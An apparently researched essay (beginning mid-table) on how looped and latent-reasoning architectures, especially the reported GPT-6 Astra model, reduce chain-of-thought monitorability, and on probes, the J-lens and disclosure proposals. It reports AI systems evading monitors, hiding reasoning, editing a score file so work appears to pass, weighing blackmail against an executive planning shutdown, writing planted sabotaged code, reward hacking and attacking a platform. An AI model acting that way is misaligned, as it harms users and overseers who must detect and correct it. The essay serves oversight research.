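|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answering directly | 12 | 804 |
| GPT-2 Small with six latent thoughts | 72 | 4,824 |
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 5,220 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 120 | 10,440 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 | 10,440 |
| 120 layers, looped twice | 240 | 20,880 |
| 120 layers with 1,000 latent thoughts | 120,000 | 10,440,000 |

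Looping therefore raises the depth only if the developer doesn't reduce the number of layers to match. According to Redwood Research, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the maximum has grown slowly in recent years. Latent reasoning could reach depths hundreds of times greater.

Writing more text doesn't raise the depth, because the count starts again at every readable token. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning has the same depth as one that answers immediately with the same amount of text in its context. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change it either. GPT-2 Small had a depth of about 804 both before and after Deng and colleagues taught it to multiply without writing out the steps. Depth limits how much hidden sequential computation a model can do, and the time horizon shows how much the model has learned to do within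 that limit.

The measure's main practical advantage is that a developer can calculate the depth before training starts. However, if reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text would still count as readable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has a high depth for its number of layers, but Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations. Redwood is more concerned about Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, whose unusual layers also give it a high depth.

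The choice of what to call readable can matter more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it over as many as 48 steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth in two ways. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, its upper bound is 23,571, about 1.1 times the 21,235 they found for a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth is approximately 48 times larger. (These bounds come from a different program and can't be compared directly with Redwood's limit of 17,000.)

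### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, its then-unreleased model. The report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that recurrent depth is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more computation before it has to write something down.

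Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, investigators relied on the models' readable chains of thought to work out what had happened.

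Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to the post.

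A factor of two rules out the most worrying designs, such as a model that feeds hidden states back to itself thousands of times, but still leaves room for a meaningful change. If every step of a task depends on the one before, doubling the depth at most doubles the number of steps a model can do internally. But if the steps can be merged in pairs, going from 10 rounds of merging to 20 raises the limit from about a thousand steps to a million. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes. In the small looped models that Saunshi and colleagues trained, each doubling of depth added a roughly constant number of percentage points. Redwood Research notes that even a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

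### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, though apparently only on tasks that need little written reasoning.

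The same report describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. But monitors that read a model's chain of thought may also raise fewer flags if it contains less evidence of misbehavior. The simulation would be stronger evidence of better alignment if the flags depended only on Astra's actions.

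Part of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, points out that Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol, which gives a monitor less to read. When Astra reasons at length, its reasoning still gives monitors a good deal of information. OpenAI also found that monitors that see only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models, so the decline is mainly in what overseers can learn from the written reasoning.

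The UK AISI tested Astra before its release and estimated its no-CoT time horizon in mathematics at 30 minutes. According to the system card, Astra's training data may have contained test problems or close copies of them, which could have inflated this estimate. The institute also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how easily monitors could oversee Astra when it works as an agent.

Contamination could change the horizon substantially even if it affected only a few problems at the long end of the scale, because a model that remembers an answer can give it without any reasoning, written or hidden. Outside researchers have trouble checking for this because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning.

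*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the *Think Fast* researchers, tests Astra on 37 of their benchmarks, 31 of which require an answer in a single forward pass. It puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This agrees with the UK AISI's estimate. The benchmarks cover more than mathematics, though contamination could affect them too.

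The range is wide because the tests have become too easy. Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails, and the suite has few of those for Astra.

Even the low end of the range is above what the same researchers had predicted. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

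### Capability, architecture or training data?

In September, OpenAI said Astra had become harder to monitor because it was more intelligent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes this explanation from Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company. He ruled out architecture changes and direct pressure on the chain of thought during training as causes.

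Greater capability must be part of the explanation. A model that is better at mathematics will usually be better at it without writing, and so has less need to write out the steps. The size of the jump is harder to explain by capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives 5 to 9 minutes as the horizon expected from Astra's general ability. Astra's actual horizon of 30 minutes is 3.3 to 6 times as long. If size alone accounted for the difference, the fit from *Think Fast* implies that Astra would need roughly 12 to 40 times as many weights as a model with the expected horizon. However, better data and longer training can also raise the horizon, and the expected figure is one commentator's judgment.

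Astra's scores give some support to the architectural explanation. The model improved most clearly on tasks that require one step after another, such as following a chain of look-ups, computing hashes and solving the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI. Extra depth should help most on these tasks. Saunshi and colleagues similarly found that looping small models improved their reasoning much more than their recall of facts. But a model that had learned to use the same layers more efficiently would also improve on sequential tasks, so the scores can't settle the question. Redwood Research says that the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

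In November, OpenAI published a study of what affects monitorability that complicates its earlier account. The researchers did not measure monitorability directly. They followed two things that they expect to reduce it, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. The two had different causes:

| What changed | What it can increase |
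|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes to the architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability |
| Training data written by other models | CoT controllability |

OpenAI's own evidence therefore shows that architecture can increase hidden reasoning, so the company can't dismiss architecture as a cause in general. Korbak's statement about Astra is consistent with this, since the looping in that model may have been too limited to matter much.

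Intelligence also seems too broad an explanation for the rise in controllability. According to the system card, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its own reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Base models don't need to control a chain of thought to predict text well, and OpenAI attributes such increases to later training and to the data. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on how developers use it. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites an OpenAI paper from March 2026 in which reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

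The same commentator also suggests that a model could learn what monitors look for from its pretraining data, which now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor their models' reasoning. He or she observes that Astra's monitorability fell mainly on tests where its reasoning could count against it, such as those involving destructive actions, and stayed almost perfect on some others. An ability to work without writing would not by itself produce that pattern, unless the tests where monitorability fell also need less reasoning. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations for Astra.

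### Better prediction means less writing

The cause with the widest reach is perplexity, the standard measure of how well a base model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to reduce perplexity because models with lower perplexity usually perform better on almost everything else.

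draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity become models with greater no-CoT ability after fine-tuning. The correlation is strong, and it agrees with OpenAI's finding. draganover concludes that progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor through their chains of thought, and that architectural improvements such as looping can add to the effect.

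The link is not surprising, since pretraining consists of no-CoT tasks. Each prediction takes one forward pass, and the model can't write its own notes before predicting the next word. But only a small share of tokens depend on calculations that the text leaves out. Suppose one token in a thousand requires such a calculation, and a model's probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by log 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002, so this large gain in hidden reasoning lowers perplexity by only 0.2%. The correlation therefore probably reflects many abilities improving together as developers add data, weights and computation, rather than perplexity measuring hidden reasoning directly.

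For this reason, two models with the same perplexity may differ in how much they can do without written reasoning. For example, Saunshi and colleagues' looped 12-layer model predicted text less well than their ordinary 24-layer model but solved more word problems, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have underestimated it.

The same comparison could help test the explanations for Astra's horizon. If the horizon is close to what we would expect from Astra's perplexity, based on OpenAI's models without loops, then better prediction is enough to explain it. If the horizon is well above that, recurrent depth and contamination of the test problems become more likely explanations.

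## What could replace or preserve the readable trace?

Developers could try to read a model's hidden computation directly, or they could keep enough of the reasoning in text for a monitor to follow. Reading hidden states already works for some narrow purposes, such as detecting that a small model took its answer from a hint, and OpenAI uses it in internal monitoring. Published tests don't show that it can recover a long hidden plan. Keeping the reasoning in text makes models slower, and it may not help overseers for long, because models need less written reasoning as they improve.

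### Monitoring with and without text

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared the two approaches on four versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answers directly, one writes out its steps, and two use latent thoughts (CODI and SIM-CoT). The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020, and tested whether a monitor could tell when the model had relied on it.

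The hint was always correct, so the researchers ran each question with and without it. They counted the model as relying on the hint only if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. They showed the monitor only the run with the hint.

Some of the models did not follow hints at first, and CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when a hint was present. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned every model until it answered more than 90% of hinted questions correctly, while its accuracy on questions without hints changed little. They tested versions that were saved at different points in this training and relied on the hint to different degrees.

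Some of the monitors were language models fine-tuned to read text. The text was either the model's own output or a translation of its latent thoughts made with the logit lens. The others were activation probes, small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, here at the tokens of the answer. The table gives average ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The monitors trained on questions like those in GSM8K and in ECQA, a commonsense benchmark. SVAMP and SIQA contain less familiar questions of the same two kinds. (The GSM8K and ECQA figures follow from the scores on the unfamiliar sets and the changes that the paper reports.)

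| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Explicit CoT | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Translated thoughts | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Translated thoughts | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
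| SIM-CoT | Hidden states | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No-CoT | Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Written steps helped the monitor in mathematics because they often contradicted the answer when the model relied on the hint. The answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of those cases, compared with 4% of the others. On commonsense questions, the model could usually write plausible support for whatever the hint suggested, so its steps revealed little about whether it had relied on the hint. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 when the researchers forced a contradiction by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant examples with reasoning from random questions.

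Translating the latent thoughts closed most of the gap in mathematics but didn't help on commonsense questions. SIM-CoT's own decoder worked worse than the logit lens on GSM8K. On ECQA, it decoded every thought into the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People".

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's hidden states than on whether the reasoning was latent. Their conclusion holds for hints, but copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning. Probes worked very well on the no-CoT model, which has no intermediate reasoning to hide, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans that take many hidden steps. The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar commonsense questions when the model used latent thoughts. The probe score for SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

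### Probes on frontier models

Probes need almost no extra computation because they are small classifiers that check hidden states the network computes anyway, whereas a language model acting as a monitor has to read a whole transcript. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The probes are followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

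In this order, probes are well suited to screening. Suppose 100 of a million runs involve misbehavior, and a probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would pass about 10,000 runs to the reviewing model, which would then have 99% less to read. But if the later layers saw only flagged runs, they would never see the ten bad runs that the probe missed.

OpenAI had already added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect people using the model for cyberattacks. With Astra, it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use that involves tools, which it says takes significant computation. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time.

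A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. It may flag a run as reward hacking without showing the method of cheating, and training it requires labeled examples. Ferreira and colleagues could get labels by running each question twice, but a developer can't do this for misbehavior that nobody has thought of. They also cite work showing that probes are vulnerable to obfuscation, where a model's hidden states change so that the probe no longer detects the behavior. Using a probe's output as a training reward could therefore make the probe unreliable, just as penalizing a written trace can make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

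### The J-lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a hidden state into a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced it, presents it as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens often gives unreadable results in earlier layers, because it assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. The J-lens first converts the state with a matrix J_l made for layer l:

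p = softmax(W · norm(J_l · h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state, and W, norm and softmax are the same output steps as in the logit lens. The matrix is an average of derivatives:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Each derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position t would affect the last layer's state at the same or a later position, t′. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. In a single prompt, a state might make a word more likely only because of the surrounding text. Averaging leaves the words that the state generally makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

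In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

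Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how the company has used the lens to look for misbehavior. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

A list of words can be hard to interpret. In an older test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to noticing a test, it sometimes attempted blackmail. An overseer who saw only the word "blackmail" couldn't have known whether the model was planning it or accurately describing the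 situation.

The lens, in its basic form, is also limited to concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Other researchers can study it on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small case. But the method depends on the model holding its intermediate results in a form close to words, and a model that learned to reason through thousands of latent thoughts might not hold them that way.

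### Checking a translation without a reference text

Nobody can read a model's hidden states directly, so researchers can't check a translation of them into text the way a bilingual person checks a translation between two languages. They have to check it by its consequences.

One way to check what a lens reads in a model's hidden state is to edit the state and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose the lens finds 48 as the model works out 12 × 34. If researchers replace the pattern for 48 with the one for 58, the answer should change from 408 to 418. If it stays at 408, the 48 was either a misreading or a copy the model didn't use. Anthropic's spider test works this way. In a broader version, swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the right ones for China.

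Researchers can also test the lens on a model with a planted goal, so that they know what the lens should find. Anthropic applied the lens to a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where the output looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response. It showed nothing like this for an unmodified model. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

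These tests can confirm what a lens finds, but they can't rule out that it has missed something. To check for gaps, researchers can delete everything the lens can read and test what the model can still do. After Anthropic did this, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning tasks fell to near zero. This is good evidence that the lens covers what those tasks require. If a model could still carry out sabotage after the same deletion, the lens would be missing what the sabotage requires.

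### Keeping the reasoning in text

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing an architecture that has to write out long sequences of reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer such architectures, all else equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It doesn't recommend publishing the traces, because public attention could push developers to clean them up.

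"All else equal" leaves open how much performance a company should give up. Hashim reports that some safety researchers would rule out the trade altogether. They see any step that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance as "crossing the Rubicon", because a firm norm is easier to defend than a limit on how much hidden reasoning is acceptable. One company would find such a norm hard to keep alone, because it would give up performance while its rivals moved ahead. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, says that Pachocki responded quickly to the reports about Astra to prevent misunderstandings that could start a race to the bottom on monitorability.

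Companies can also pay for more text by running a smaller model for longer, as OpenAI did in tests in 2025. The evidence for this trade is limited because the researchers trained each model only once and didn't account for users' longer waits. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that simply giving a small model a lot of reasoning training is unlikely to move its reasoning into text. It proposes a network that varies how much computation it uses, but the results so far are preliminary.

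An option that takes less computation is to question the model after it has answered. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy", with the original reasoning and answer still in the context. Monitors generally did better when they could also read the new chain of thought, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Seeing only the model's reply to the follow-up helped less. If a developer questioned one run in 50, and each follow-up took as much computation as the original run, total computation would rise by only 2%. But the model writes the new reasoning after it has answered, so that reasoning could be inaccurate without affecting the original result.

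### What companies could disclose

Outsiders currently have little way to tell how much hidden reasoning a company's designs allow. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to report this regularly. It suggests measuring opaque serial depth for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before investing heavily in it.

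Third parties would verify the figures without needing to see the designs. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. A company could state the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, which would reveal little about how it built the network. It should also say whether its agents exchange hidden states, since the depth figure doesn't always reflect this.

Redwood also proposes comparing how much a new design improves no-CoT ability with how much it improves overall ability. If no-CoT ability rises more than the past relationship between the two would predict, the design probably favors hidden reasoning.

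The proposal also asks for direct tests of monitoring. In one test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor reads its chain of thought. Testers would start by telling the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it's doing. The fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the prompt-only versions. Outside experts would see the full results, perhaps every six months, and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy on which designs worry it, what evidence would show that they are safe to use, and how it weighs monitorability against performance.

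*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks companies to give outside researchers access and to report four indicators. Two describe how natural and how faithful the trace is, and the other two describe how much monitoring detects and how much the trace adds to it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reports all four.

Reports could cover test results, design or both. A participant in the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues for both, saying that monitorability tests alone will overestimate safety. An agreement on architecture would also give interpretability research more time.

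In Europe, some of this reporting already goes to a regulator. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models report this to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models. Signing is voluntary, and the filings go to the regulator rather than the public, whereas Redwood wants outside scientists to be able to use the information.

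### The case against relying on text

The strongest objection to these measures is that the readable trace may be disappearing anyway. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a model is safe enough, and says it has so far relied partly on chains of thought. Yet OpenAI's research links lower perplexity, which means better text prediction, to greater ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought. A worldwide ban on looped models and latent thoughts wouldn't stop this ability from growing unless companies also stopped improving their base models.

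Traces have also quickly become less trustworthy. In the November 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that monitoring works partly because models have difficulty suppressing information even when told to. Less than a year later, Astra followed instructions about its own reasoning more often than not in OpenAI's tests. A company whose safeguards relied on this difficulty would already need new ones.

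Giving up hidden reasoning also has drawbacks, since developers would lose the speed of hybrid agents and the memory savings of looped models. A rule against looping could be arbitrary, because running a network twice adds no more opaque serial depth than doubling its layers, and nobody proposes banning deeper networks. Wang and colleagues' results on small looped models and Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth suggest that overseers may lose little from modest looping.

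These arguments show that a readable trace isn't enough more convincingly than they show that companies should give it up. A trace that catches some misbehavior is still useful while it lasts, and researchers could use that time to develop better ways of reading hidden states. The argument for modest looping is harder to dismiss, but it supports limiting total depth rather than leaving it unlimited.

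### What each side would have to show

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove to rely on a model's written reasoning. The model must lack dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and monitors must be able to detect any dangerous capabilities it gains by writing it out. The first condition is getting harder to meet. Given Astra's no-CoT time horizon in mathematics, developers can no longer assume that it couldn't plan sabotage without writing out the steps, although the mathematics result doesn't show that it could. They would have to test the model directly on dangerous tasks, after fine-tuning it to do them without a written trace.

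A developer who wants to replace the readable trace would need to show that its tools catch as much misbehavior in a latent model as a text monitor catches in an equally capable model that writes out its reasoning. The test should include models trained to evade the probes and kinds of misbehavior the probes weren't trained on. Ferreira and colleagues' comparison includes neither and covers one small base model.

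For modest recurrence, the most useful evidence would come from comparing two large models with the same training data and general ability, one looped and one not. If the looped model could do no more reasoning than the other without writing out the steps, and monitors caught its misbehavior just as often, then looping would not have made the model measurably harder to oversee.
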